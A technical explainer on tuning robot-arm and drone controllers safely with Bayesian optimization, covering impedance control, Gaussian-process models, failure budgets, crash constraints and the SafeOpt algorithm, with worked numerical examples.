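# Safe controller tuning and policy search on real robot arms

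## Why tuning a robot arm by trial is risky

Controller tuning means choosing the numbers that set how a machine's controller behaves, such as how hard it pulls the machine back when it strays, how strongly it brakes, and how it trades speed against accuracy. An engineer usually tunes a robot arm by hand, running a movement, watching, changing a gain (one of these numbers) and running it again. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) describes this process as tedious and time-consuming.

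An algorithm can take over the tuning. It proposes a setting, the arm performs the task once, sensors record how well it went, and the algorithm uses that result to propose the next setting. Researchers call each run a trial and the general approach policy search, where a policy is any rule that turns what the robot senses into what its motors do. Trials are risky because they happen on a real machine, and any arm strong enough to be useful can also break its own gears or a person's wrist.

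### A spring between the hand and the path

Several experiments in this field use Franka Emika's Panda, an arm with seven joints, each with its own motor. Six numbers specify the hand's position and orientation, so the seventh joint allows the elbow to swing while the hand stays still. The controller reads the joint angles and commands a torque at each joint, typically about a thousand times a second.

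An impedance controller chooses those torques so that the hand behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to a point moving along the desired path. *Imp-ACT* (2026), a study of robots learning contact-heavy tasks from demonstrations, gives the usual form of the law:

F = K(x_d − x) + D(ẋ_d − ẋ)

Here x_d is where the hand should be, x is where it is, and the dots mark velocities. K is the stiffness and D the damping. The controller converts the force F into joint torques and adds enough torque to cancel gravity. When the hand is 5 cm off its path, a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre produces a pull of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of milk, and a stiffness of 2,000 produces a pull of 100 newtons.

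Damping can be calculated from stiffness. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k settles fastest without overshooting when the damping equals 2√(mk). Sukhija and colleagues set the damping in each direction to 2√K, the value for a mass of one, so choosing the stiffness K in a direction also sets the damping.

Too little stiffness lets friction, a dragging cable or the arm's own momentum carry the hand off its path, where it may hit a nearby wall. A soft arm also fails at tasks that require pushing. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) explains that force is stiffness times tracking error, so once the error is capped for safety, a soft arm cannot overcome resistance above a certain size. The paper also notes that unless the controller measures contact force, a fixed set of gains can make the arm physically soft in one posture and stiff in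 another, because its apparent mass changes as it folds and stretches.

Too much stiffness makes contact dangerous. If something blocks the hand 5 cm short of its target, the stiff controller above pushes on it with 100 newtons. *UltraHiT* (2025) uses a Franka arm to move an ultrasound probe over a patient's neck, and its controller lowers the stiffness when the contact force gets too high.

High stiffness can also make the arm shake, because real motors respond late and real gears have play. When the motors respond late, a stiff controller keeps pushing the hand after it has passed its target, then pushes back too late as well, and the swings can grow. The textbook theory does not predict this because it assumes an arm that behaves exactly like an ideal spring and damper. *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026) restates the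 standard result that, in free motion, this ideal behaviour is stable for any positive constant stiffness, damping and inertia.

### The problem in symbols

Let a stand for the list of controller parameters, f(a) for how well the arm does the task with them, and g₁(a), g₂(a) and so on for the safety constraints, each arranged so that a negative value means a violation. Tuning is then

maximise f(a) subject to gᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for every i.

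In the hardware experiment by Sukhija and colleagues, the arm follows a path near a wall. The list a holds three numbers, each between 0 and 1.2, that scale the stiffness of the manufacturer's own controller along three axes. A value of 1 reproduces the factory setting. The objective f rewards accurate tracking, and the constraint is on the hand's distance from the wall. They define a constraint by its worst moment in the trial, so a movement that touches the wall only in the tenth second still fails. If the rule were to stay at least 2 cm away and the closest approach were 3 cm, g(a) would be 1 cm.

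Nobody has a formula for f or g, so the only way to learn their values is to run a trial. The trial returns f(a) + ε and g(a) + ε, where ε is random error from sensors, friction and small differences in how the movement began. Because the same parameters give different scores each time, a trial that barely cleared the limit is weak evidence that the next one with those parameters will clear it too.

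Good settings sometimes lie close to the limits. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) includes a simulated Franka task in which the reward favours reaching a target quickly with small control inputs, while the constraint requires the distance to the target to shrink sufficiently. The region with higher rewards also had low constraint values, so a learner that kept well away from the limit would have stayed safe but found only a mediocre controller.

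### Why a simulator does not settle it

Searching in a simulator can't damage the arm, but settings that are safe there may not be safe on the real machine. Sukhija and colleagues mapped the safe settings in their simulator with a plain grid search, which they say they could not have done on the real arm. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a robot hand trained in simulation, explains that simulators often simplify or leave out the behaviour of real motors, so the same commands produce different forces and motion on the machine. The causes it gives include play in the transmission, delayed response and crude models of contact. These determine whether a stiff arm shakes and how hard it hits.

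Researchers call the difference between simulation and the real robot the sim-to-real gap, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys it. Because of this gap, a high score in simulation is little more than a reason to try a setting. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) take the view that simulation models cannot solve the tuning problem but may supply a safe place to start.

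Marco-Valle (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization in Robot Learning*, notes that trials on hardware take time to prepare and run, and that the hardware deteriorates and breaks. Marco-Valle also treats some controller failures, those where someone has to hit the emergency stop, as practically unavoidable when a robot learns from data. Sukhija and colleagues repeated their searches twenty times in simulation, with 200 trials each, but only three times on the arm, with 50 trials each.

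### Predicting the untried setting

With so few trials to spend, each has to inform the learner about settings it has not run. The usual tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every setting at once. It rests on the assumption that similar settings score similarly. The kernel, a function k(a, a′), fixes how similar. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, report that two families dominate in practice, the Matérn kernels and the squared exponential. The latter is

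k(a, a′) = s² exp(−(a − a′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the typical size of the variation in scores and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly the distance over which one result still carries information about another. Matérn kernels work the same way but allow rougher functions.

After n trials the model's prediction at any setting a is a bell curve with this mean and variance (assuming an average score of zero before any trial):

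μₙ(a) = kₙ(a) (Kₙ + η²I)⁻¹ Yₙ

σₙ²(a) = k(a, a) − kₙ(a) (Kₙ + η²I)⁻¹ kₙ(a)ᵀ

Yₙ is the column of scores so far, Kₙ is the table of kernel values between every pair of past trials, kₙ(a) is the row of kernel values between a and each past trial, η² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of past scores. The variance starts at its prior value and falls near past trials. Yₙ does not appear in the second formula, so with the kernel fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the trials were, not on their scores.

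In a made-up example, the learner tunes one parameter, a, which scales the factory stiffness and can be set from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. Scores measure tracking accuracy, shifted so that 0 is the expected score before any trial. Three trials have scored −0.5 at a = 0.4, then 0.2 at 0.6 and 0.6 at 0.8, so stiffer has been better so far. With s = 1, ℓ = 0.2 and a noise level η of 0.1, the formulas give these values.

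| Stiffness scale a | Predicted score μ | Uncertainty σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 2.0 |

The model's uncertainty is low at 0.8, where there is a trial. At 1.2, the trials provide almost no information, so the prediction returns to the model's starting guess despite the upward trend. Doubling the length scale ℓ to 0.4 changes the prediction at 1.2 from 0.07 with an uncertainty of 0.99 to 0.41 with an uncertainty of 0.64. The uncertainty falls only because the assumed length scale changed, since the arm has run no new trials.

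### Where the ordinary loop sends the arm

Bayesian optimization uses this model in a loop. It fits the Gaussian process to all trials so far, scores every candidate setting with an acquisition function, runs the arm at the highest-scoring setting, adds the result to the data and repeats. One of the simplest acquisition functions is the upper confidence bound, μ(a) + βσ(a). A setting can score highly because its predicted performance μ(a) is good or because the uncertainty σ(a) is large, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts.

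The last column of the table applies this rule with β = 2, which selects 1.2, the stiffest setting available. The model predicts a mediocre score there, and the rule selects it only because that prediction is so uncertain.

Suppose that on this arm any value of a above 1.1 sets off the shaking described earlier, and the hand swings into the wall. The rule could not have prevented this, because its formula doesn't include the wall. If the engineer repairs the arm and enters a score of −0.9 for the fourth trial, the fifth trial will use a = 0, at the opposite end of the range, where the spring exerts no force and nothing holds the hand to its path.

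The algorithm's jump to the edge of the range is normal. Stenger and colleagues show it in a tutorial example where the algorithm tunes one gain, between −10 and −2, for a cart balancing a pole. After three random trials, their model predicted low cost near −10 but was also highly uncertain there, so the algorithm, using a more elaborate acquisition function, tried −10 next, which is sensible exploration for a cart in a tutorial.

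One response is to model g as well as f and steer the search away from settings that look unsafe. One such method, expected improvement with constraints, multiplies a setting's expected improvement by the probability that it satisfies the constraints. This discourages violations but doesn't forbid them, because a large enough expected improvement can outweigh a low probability of safety. In a simulated path-following task, Sukhija and colleagues found that this method performed about as well as their own safe algorithm but averaged more than fifteen unsafe trials, while theirs had none. *GoSafe* (2021) reports 10 and 7 failures for a comparison method in its pendulum experiments. A stricter alternative is to search only the safe set, which contains the settings for which there is already enough evidence of safety.

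### Few parameters, few trials

Bayesian optimization of this kind works when there are few parameters to tune. In the example, a trial at 0.8 was informative about 0.9 because the two are close. Covering the range from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2 takes seven trials for one parameter, 343 for three, and more than 280 million for ten. Nobody runs such a grid, but as parameters are added, an untried setting quickly ends up far from every trial.

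An impedance controller leaves only a few constants to tune because its spring law already handles the arm's motion from one millisecond to the next. Stenger and colleagues describe this as turning a dynamic problem into a static one. They say the search takes tens of experiments, whereas deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, typically needs millions of interactions. A network has thousands or millions of weights and must also learn the moment-to-moment control.

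*A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) cites older results on real robots that show how many trials learning can take. A hand-designed policy for getting hold of a ball took 672 trials to optimise even though it had just four parameters, so a policy with few parameters can still need many trials. A neural network for grasping needed about 800,000 grasps, which 6 to 14 arms collected over two months.

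A short list of parameters limits how well a controller can perform. A spring-and-damper law, for example, can do no better than its best stiffness and damping settings allow. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that the person who chose the compact form has no estimate of how much better a richer one would have done. That loss is probably acceptable for following a path past a wall, but it would not be for folding laundry.

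Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimization tuned a controller directly on hardware. The vast majority adjusted fewer than ten parameters. Over half (57) used the plain loop with no extensions, the same loop that sent the made-up arm to 1.2. Many of those labs probably avoided trouble by choosing a modest range of settings beforehand, since engineers often base the search range on experience. Sixteen papers used safe exploration and seventeen concerned manipulation, but only one did both. The review is incomplete. Its main search looked for "Bayesian optimization" in titles and abstracts, and its tables omit the wall experiment by Sukhija and colleagues, whose abstract lacks the phrase.

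## What counts as a safe trial, and which failures are allowed

Suppose an algorithm tunes an arm over 50 trials and ends with a good setting that keeps the hand well clear of a wall, but the arm hits the wall in four of the trials. Whether that run was safe depends on what the engineer wanted from it. Papers on controller tuning use at least four standards, and a method that meets one can badly fail another.

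### Four demands on a tuning run

The weakest demand concerns only the controller that comes out at the end. This is constrained optimization:

maximise f(a) subject to P(gᵢ(a) ≥ 0) ≥ α for every i.

P is a probability, and α is a level the engineer picks, such as 0.95. The constraint uses a probability because noise can occasionally push even a good setting over its limit. The trials themselves may violate the constraints freely. Stenger and colleagues point out that optimising without a constraint can give a useless answer. For example, setting every gain to zero minimises a controller's energy use, so the engineer has to limit the tracking error too.

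Safe optimization extends the demand to every trial. If aₜ is the setting in trial t, and there are T trials, then

gᵢ(aₜ) ≥ 0 for every i and every t from 1 to T.

No algorithm can guarantee with certainty that an untested setting is safe, so safety can be guaranteed only with high probability. It matters whether that probability covers one trial or the whole run. If each trial independently has a 95% chance of being safe, a run of 50 has about an 8% chance of no violations. Methods that offer such a guarantee, including SafeOpt, start from a safe seed, meaning one or more settings known to be safe before learning begins.

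A failure budget lies in between. It allows up to B violations:

Γ(a₁) + Γ(a₂) + … + Γ(a_T) ≤ B

where Γ(aₜ) is 1 if trial t violates any constraint and 0 otherwise. With B = 0 this is safe optimization, and with B = T it places no restriction on the trials. A budget makes sense when a failure has a modest, known price. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, give the example of a drilling machine that may break a few bits while it learns to drill faster.

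Their algorithm sets a minimum probability of safety, ρ, and adjusts it after every trial. It works with z = Φ⁻¹(ρ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and the update is

z ← z + (z_safe − z) Γ/ΔB + (z_risk − z) ΔB/(2ΔT).

ΔB is the number of failures left in the budget and ΔT the number of trials left. The two targets, z_safe and z_risk, correspond to ρ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01. Suppose ρ is 0.5 with 50 trials left. A failure that leaves five more in the budget raises ρ to about 0.64, while a failure that leaves only one raises it to about 0.99. Each trial without a failure lowers ρ a little. When ρ is 0.5 or below, the algorithm stops applying the hard cut-off and only favours settings that look safer.

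Once the budget is gone, ρ stays at 0.99, so another violation is still possible, and an engineer who can't accept one has to end the run. Marco and colleagues tested the method on mathematical functions, a neural network and a simulated cart balancing a pole, where they allowed 15 failures in 100 trials. The method found a better cart controller than two methods that did not account for the budget, but none of these tests involved a physical robot.

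Crash constraints deal with trials that end early and return no score. Each trial returns a label l(a), which is 1 if the trial finished and 0 if it crashed, and a score exists only when the label is 1. The problem becomes

maximise f(a) subject to P(l(a) = 1) ≥ α.

This describes what the learner gets from a failed trial but doesn't specify how many failures are acceptable, so an engineer can combine it with a failure budget. Stenger and colleagues also count a trial as a "crash" if an operator or an automatic safety function aborts it because the behaviour looks dangerous, even if the robot has touched nothing.

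### Violations, damage and near-misses

A violation is a trial in which a measured quantity passes its limit. Damage is physical harm to the robot, its surroundings or a person. Either can happen without the other. If the rule is to stay at least 2 cm from a wall, a robot hand that comes within 1.5 cm breaks the rule without hitting anything. If the engineer moves the limit to the wall's surface, the same movement is no longer a violation, but any violation is a collision. A count of violations therefore means little unless the reader knows how far the limit is from actual harm. A failure budget has the same weakness, since Γ is 1 for both the half-centimetre violation and the collision.

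A trial can damage the arm without violating a safety constraint when nobody is measuring the part that breaks. For example, shaking can wear out a gearbox while the arm's hand stays a safe distance from everything.

A near-miss is a trial in which a backup controller, an automatic stop or a person had to step in to prevent a violation or damage. Suppose the hand moves too fast toward the wall, a monitor triggers a stop at 4 cm, and the arm comes to rest at 2.2 cm. The trial broke no limit and harmed nothing, so a log of violations would omit it, but it counts as a failure under crash constraints. If two labs ran the same ten trials and all ended in such stops, one could truthfully report zero violations and the other ten failures.

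An automatic stop may also cause harm. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) taught a small four-legged robot to jump. High jumps drew so much current that the voltage dropped, which triggered a safe mode on the control boards. The safe mode shut down all the motors, causing the robot to land badly and fall.

### The worst moment and the running total

In symbols, the worst-moment constraint from the wall experiment is

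g(a) = minimum over time of h(t)

where h(t) is the distance to the wall at time t, minus the required distance. An alternative is to limit a total, by adding up some cost c(t) over the trial and requiring the sum to stay below C.

A rule that limits the total excess force over time can count a short, hard blow the same as a long, slight push. A force 100 newtons above the permitted level for 0.02 seconds adds 2 newton-seconds to the total, and so does a force 1 newton above it for two seconds, which a person might barely notice. A rule that limits the force at the worst moment separates these cases, but it also makes a single faulty sensor reading look like a violation.

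A summed cost and a worst-moment rule also behave differently when a trial stops early. Suppose a shaking arm accumulates 11 units of cost per second and the limit is 100. Over a full ten-second trial the total is 110, a violation. If an operator stops the arm after four seconds, the total is only 44, so the sooner the operator reacts, the safer the setting looks. With a worst-moment rule, a monitor that stops the arm close to the wall leaves a low value of g, because the arm's closeness to the wall triggered the stop. Neither measure covers the rest of the movement, so a positive g from an interrupted trial doesn't prove that the whole movement would have been safe.

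Scores have the same problem. If the score is the total tracking error, an arm that hits the wall and switches off in the first second accumulates only one second of error, so it can score better than an arm that finishes the trial. Some studies of walking robots avoid this by scoring the distance covered before a fall, so an early fall scores badly.

### Arms that were allowed to fail

A rule that keeps the arm away from surfaces can't be used when the task is to press on one. In the 2017 paper *Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Combined Interaction Force/Task Space Controllers for Manipulations*, Drieß, Englert and Toussaint had a PR2, a two-armed research robot, press on a cabinet with a force of 2 newtons. A trial succeeded if the hand made contact and kept it. The peak force at the moment of contact affected only the score, so an arm that hit the cabinet hard and stayed in contact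 still succeeded. Most failures in this task were harmless ones in which the arm never reached the cabinet, because the robot's model left out friction and the gain was too low.

A year earlier, Englert and Toussaint had used the same kind of robot to open a door in *Combined Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation Skills*. A person first guided the arm through the movement. An optimiser then calculated a smoother path, which had 1,057 parameters, so the trials only had to settle two numbers for how the fingers gripped the handle. A trial failed if the door stayed shut.

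Failure did not mean exceeding a force limit in either study. *Bayesian optimization with unknown constraints in graphical skill models for compliant manipulation* (Gabler and Wollherr, 2022) came closer to a real safety constraint. A stiff industrial arm had to find a screwhead with a screwdriver and insert the tip. Contact was necessary, but a trial failed if the force reached a maximum, if the tip lost contact, or if the force fluctuated too much. The maximum was checked against force readings filtered over a window of about 0.3 seconds. If the filter is a plain average, a knock lasting 0.03 seconds would register at about a tenth of its true force, so the check could miss a brief force above the maximum.

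| Task | What the trials tuned | Trials | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing on a cabinet (Drieß and colleagues) | Approach speed, velocity gain, force-control coefficient | 127 | 10 |
| Pressing and then sliding (Drieß and colleagues) | The same three | 100 | 21 |
| Opening a door (Englert and Toussaint) | Finger position on the handle, finger opening | 40 | 14 |
| Inserting a screwdriver (Gabler and Wollherr) | Speed, two force-control gains | 25 runs of 60 for each method | No total given |

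The PR2 studies use the same search rule, which led to some of these failures by design. It fits one Gaussian process to the scores and a second to the record of successes and failures, starting from the assumption that untried settings fail. The next trial is either the setting inside the predicted success region that is most likely to beat the best score, or the setting on the region's edge where the second model is most uncertain. The predicted chance of success on that edge is one half, which is a reasonable risk when the robot is learning about a door handle but would be reckless when its hand is moving near someone's face.

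The rule still beat a blind search. In an experiment similar to the cabinet task, a grid search failed in 25 of 45 trials and brought no significant improvement, whereas the learned controller cut the cost from 2.56 to 1.22. The evidence from the door is weaker, because the difference in failure rates could easily be chance. Over four runs of 100 trials, the rule failed 15.7% of the time and an evolutionary search 19.0%, but the evolutionary search's rate varied by about ten percentage points between runs. The evolutionary search's failures were, however, more than twice as far from the success region as the rule's, measured by the settings of the two parameters.

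Gabler and Wollherr found that even the weakest requirement, a valid controller at the end, can be hard to meet. They compared four methods, using a recorded grid search as the ground truth. The most reliable method, the PR2 rule, picked a valid setting as the best in 53.7% of cases, and the least reliable did so in 23.6%. In this task, approaching faster improved the score until the trial failed, so the best setting lay on the limit, and a small error in estimating that limit gave an invalid setting. Their own two methods split the task into stages, so that a failure on first contact counted only against the parameters already in use. These methods collected successful trials sooner than the PR2 rule but chose a valid final setting less often.

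### Learning from a trial with no score

A Gaussian process needs a numerical score for every trial, but a crashed trial doesn't produce one. A simple workaround is to assign every crash the same very bad score. *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) explains that this penalty creates an abrupt change in the score at the edge of the crash region, which conflicts with the Gaussian process's assumption that the function is smooth.

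The made-up arm from earlier, which shook and hit the wall at a stiffness scale of 1.2, shows how much this can matter. The table gives the model's predictions before the crash and after it, with either a fixed penalty of −10 or a milder penalty of −2.9.

| Stiffness scale a | Before the crash | Penalty of −10 | Penalty of −2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
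| 1.0 | 0.32 | −4.72 | −1.16 |

The factory setting of 1.0 is safe on this arm, but the penalty of −10 lowers its prediction so much that the search will avoid it. The same penalty raises the prediction at 0.7 to 0.81, above the arm's best score of 0.6, because the smooth curve has to pass through the good score at 0.8 and then drop steeply, which makes it bulge upwards just before.

The figure of −2.9 comes from the method of von Rohr and colleagues, which they tried on a system of water tanks. They replace the missing score with a virtual one. Written for a score that the learner maximises, it is

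ŷ = min(μ(â), μ(a*)) − βσ(â)

where â is the setting that crashed, a* is the current setting, and β is usually 3. The predictions μ and σ come from the successful trials alone. Here a* is 0.8, so the virtual score is 0.07 − 3 × 0.99. The method recalculates it as results come in, and if successful trials near the crash reduce the uncertainty there, the penalty shrinks with it.

For the jumping robot, Marco and colleagues kept crashes out of the score model altogether and built a second model for the quantity that causes them. Call this quantity q(a), and let c be the level at which the machine fails, which nobody knows in advance. In the earlier notation, g(a) = c − q(a). A successful trial gives a noisy measurement y of q(a) and shows that q(a) is below c. A crash shows only that q(a) is above c. The likelihood, which says how well a possible value of q(a) fits the result, is therefore

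- after a success: the bell curve N(y; q(a), η²) if q(a) ≤ c, and 0 otherwise;
- after a crash: 1 if q(a) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

Every value above c fits a crash equally well, so nobody has to invent a score. The exact result is no longer a bell curve, but they approximate it by one with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), which gives

P(no crash) = Φ((c − μ(a)) / σ(a)).

The method estimates the threshold c from the same data, always placing it above the highest value measured in a successful trial. The search uses ordinary constrained expected improvement, with P(no crash) as the probability of safety.

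In simulated tests on a function of ten parameters, 78% of this method's trials were safe. Giving crashes a penalty score instead made 50% to 53% of trials safe, whether the penalty was a very bad score, the score of the first trial, or the worst score so far. Separating crashes from scores therefore mattered far more than the size of the penalty. On a six-parameter function, the advantage was only about five percentage points. SafeOpt had no violations in a two-parameter test, but it never left the region where it started.

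On the real robot, q was the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors. This is a slightly pessimistic measure of the worst moment, because the motors need not all peak at the same time. The search tuned four gains over 50 trials, ten of which failed in a corner of the search range where the gains were high. The search put the limit on q at 112.34 amperes. The best jump lifted the robot's body to 0.78 m, compared with 0.65 m after hand tuning, and drew about 104 amperes. Its gains were close to the region where trials failed.

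A robot arm could use the same model if its sensors measure the cause of failure in successful trials as well as failed ones. Sensors can measure contact force, for example, but not the chance that a trailing cable catches on a table leg. Gabler and Wollherr included the model in their screwdriver comparison, where it became numerically unstable after at most 60 trials. The setting it selected as best was valid in 29.1% of cases, a far lower rate than for the PR2 rule, which used only the record of successes and failures.

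## Expanding outward from a controller known to be safe

A crash model learns which settings are dangerous partly from trials that end in a crash. If the engineer can't accept even one collision, the learner has to infer from successful trials which other settings are safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) published SafeOpt, an algorithm for doing this, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and much of the later work on safe tuning modifies it.

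### Certifying a neighbour

SafeOpt's safe seed on an arm might be a soft controller that tracks poorly but has run many times without trouble. The algorithm can't start without a seed because a model with no data can't distinguish safe settings from unsafe ones.

SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the safety measurement g. It pairs the familiar upper confidence bound, u(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a), with a lower one:

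l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a)

(From here on, l is this lower bound, not the crash label.) If the model predicts that the hand will stay 5 cm from a wall, with an uncertainty of 0.5 cm, and β is 2, the bounds are 4 cm and 6 cm. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has computed so far, so once a setting is certified safe, it stays certified.

SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast g can change as the setting changes. It certifies an untried setting a′ if some setting a in the safe set satisfies

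l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

where ‖a − a′‖ is the distance between the two settings. The left side is the clearance that would remain if g fell at its fastest possible rate all the way from a to a′.

Suppose g is the hand's distance from a wall, so that zero means contact. The engineer knows that a stiffness scale of 0.6 keeps the hand at least 3 cm away, and L is 0.2 m per unit of stiffness scale. Changing the scale by 0.15 reduces the distance by at most 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 m, or 3 cm, so the safe set runs from 0.45 to 0.75. The learner then runs 0.75 and finds a lower bound of 4 cm there. This allows a further increase in scale of 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, which extends the safe set to 0.95.

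The result depends heavily on L, which the engineer has to choose before the learner has any data. With L at 0.4, the seed would have certified only settings from 0.525 to 0.675, and with L at 0.1 it would have certified 0.3 to 0.9. If L is too large, the learner wastes trials on tiny steps, and if L is too small, it certifies settings that make the arm hit the wall. The second failure could easily happen if the arm starts shaking abruptly at some stiffness, so that the clearance drops sharply over a small change in the setting.

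### Choosing the next trial

SafeOpt considers only the certified settings that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best. Running certified settings at random would waste most of its trials.

A setting might enlarge the safe set if a good result there would certify something new. In symbols, a is an expander if

u(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0 for at least one a′ outside the safe set.

A setting might be the best if the upper bound on its score is at least as high as every safe setting's lower bound. Writing l_f and u_f for the bounds on the score f, a is a potential maximizer if

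u_f(a) ≥ the largest l_f in the safe set.

SafeOpt pools the expanders and the potential maximizers and runs whichever setting has the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds.

The table continues the illustration after the trial at 0.75, with the stiffness scale in steps of 0.05. It shows four of the eleven certified settings, and the bounds are made up.

| Stiffness scale | Clearance, l to u (cm) | Score, l to u | Might enlarge the safe set | Might be best |
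|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 to 5 | −0.9 to 0 | Yes | No |
| 0.60 | 3 to 3.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | No | No |
| 0.75 | 4 to 4.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | No | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |

Running 0.60 again would not help the learner. Even a clearance of 3.5 cm there would certify softer settings only down to 0.425, which doesn't reach the next step at 0.40. The setting also can't reach a score of 0.4, which 0.75 almost certainly achieves. The learner runs the next trial at 0.95, where both gaps are widest.

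Suppose the lower bound at 0.95 is 2 cm, which certifies settings up to 1.05. A trial at 1.05 with a lower bound of 1 cm extends the certified set to 1.10. A trial at 1.10 with a lower bound of 0.5 cm extends it only to 1.125, short of the next setting at 1.15. The extensions shrink as the arm gets closer to the wall, so the search on this side stops by itself.

Trying settings at the edge of the safe set matters even when they look unpromising. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that runs whichever setting certified as safe has the highest upper confidence bound on its score. On random test functions, the simpler rule sometimes got stuck on a local peak because it never tried the low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, and so never certified the better ones beyond them.

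### What the proof promises

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and, after enough trials, the setting that SafeOpt recommends scores within ε of the best one it could safely have reached. The engineer picks δ. The proof assumes that L is correct, that the noise is bounded, and that the function's RKHS norm, a measure of its complexity relative to the kernel, is at most a known number B.

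The argument for safety is short. If the true function lies between the bounds at every setting and in every trial, a certified setting can't be unsafe, so the work lies in choosing β large enough. A later version of the theorem uses

β = B + 4η√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where η describes the size of the noise and γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function. A more complicated function, noisier sensors or a smaller δ each widen the bounds and slow the expansion.

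For the second part, while the safe set stays the same size, each trial reduces the uncertainty about the remaining candidates. Eventually either the set grows or the candidates' scores are known to within ε. Counting the trials this takes gives the condition

n / (β²γ) ≥ 8(N + 1) / (ε² ln(1 + 1/η²))

where N is the number of settings the learner can safely reach. For the 14 settings from 0.45 to 1.10, with noise and tolerance both at 0.1, the right side is about 2,600. Even with β²γ set to 1, far below its real value, the condition requires 2,600 trials to tune one parameter. Real runs stop after a few dozen, so in practice an engineer can rely at most on the safety half of the theorem.

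### From film ratings to quadrotors

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt without a robot, using random functions, recorded film ratings and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes can be painful. In the film test, the algorithm had to avoid recommending anything a viewer would rate below average. Ordinary Bayesian optimization broke this rule with its fourth recommendation to one viewer, while SafeOpt broke it very rarely across the data set.

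*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of the algorithm on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had to move sideways by one metre, and the learner tuned two gains of its position controller. The 10,000 candidate combinations deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. The seed was a stable but poor controller, and a trial counted as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than the seed. The limit has to be somewhat looser than the seed's performance, since otherwise there is no margin for certifying neighbouring gains as safe.

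None of the 30 flights was unsafe. The learner kept the gains very close to the seed for the first three flights, then tried gains across the safe set, and finally focused on the best region. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with both gains at 0.1, the corner of the range farthest from the seed, where the drone is unstable.

They also dropped the Lipschitz constant, because it is one more number to guess. Their version certifies a setting whenever the model's own lower bound is high enough:

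safe set = the seed, plus every a with lᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for every constraint i.

The kernel's length scale then replaces L in controlling how far safety can be inferred from a trial. The seed at 0.6 again serves as an example, with a measured clearance of 3 cm, negligible noise, a starting guess of zero clearance, a typical variation s of 3 cm and β = 2. From that single trial, the model certifies about 0.51 to 0.69 as safe with a length scale of 0.2, and 0.41 to 0.79 with a length scale of 0.4. The drone experiment used a short length scale of 0.05, fixed before the first flight.

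The flights also used a constant β of 2, although the proof requires a larger, growing value. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run. If the model were exactly right, a setting on the edge of the safe set would have about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and 30 independent trials of such settings would have about an even chance of at least one violation. Many of the flights used settings well inside the edge, so their risk was lower, but one run of 30 flights without a violation is modest evidence of safety.

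### A crash that the constraint did not rule out

In those first flights, a single number measured both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) models each safety constraint separately and requires a controller setting to satisfy all of them.

The drone made the same one-metre move with a different controller, scored by average tracking error. The controller had two parameters, a damping ratio and a time constant, with smaller time constants making it more aggressive. With a limit on tracking error as the only safety constraint, the learner certified time constants as low as 0.3, down from 0.9 for the initial safe controller. Such aggressive gains amplify measurement noise, and the drone had a serious crash that ended the experiment. The learner avoided poor tracking, as the constraint required, but a controller that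 tracked well could still be unsafe to fly.

Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation speed, because fast rotation is a sign of oscillation. The learner now stopped short of the dangerous region and found a better controller by raising the damping, which allowed a slightly smaller time constant. The move is difficult with less than 0.4 radians per second, so even good settings were usually within 0.1 radians per second of the limit.

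On a robot arm, a separate constraint on joint acceleration or motor current could catch shaking that a limit on the hand's clearance misses.

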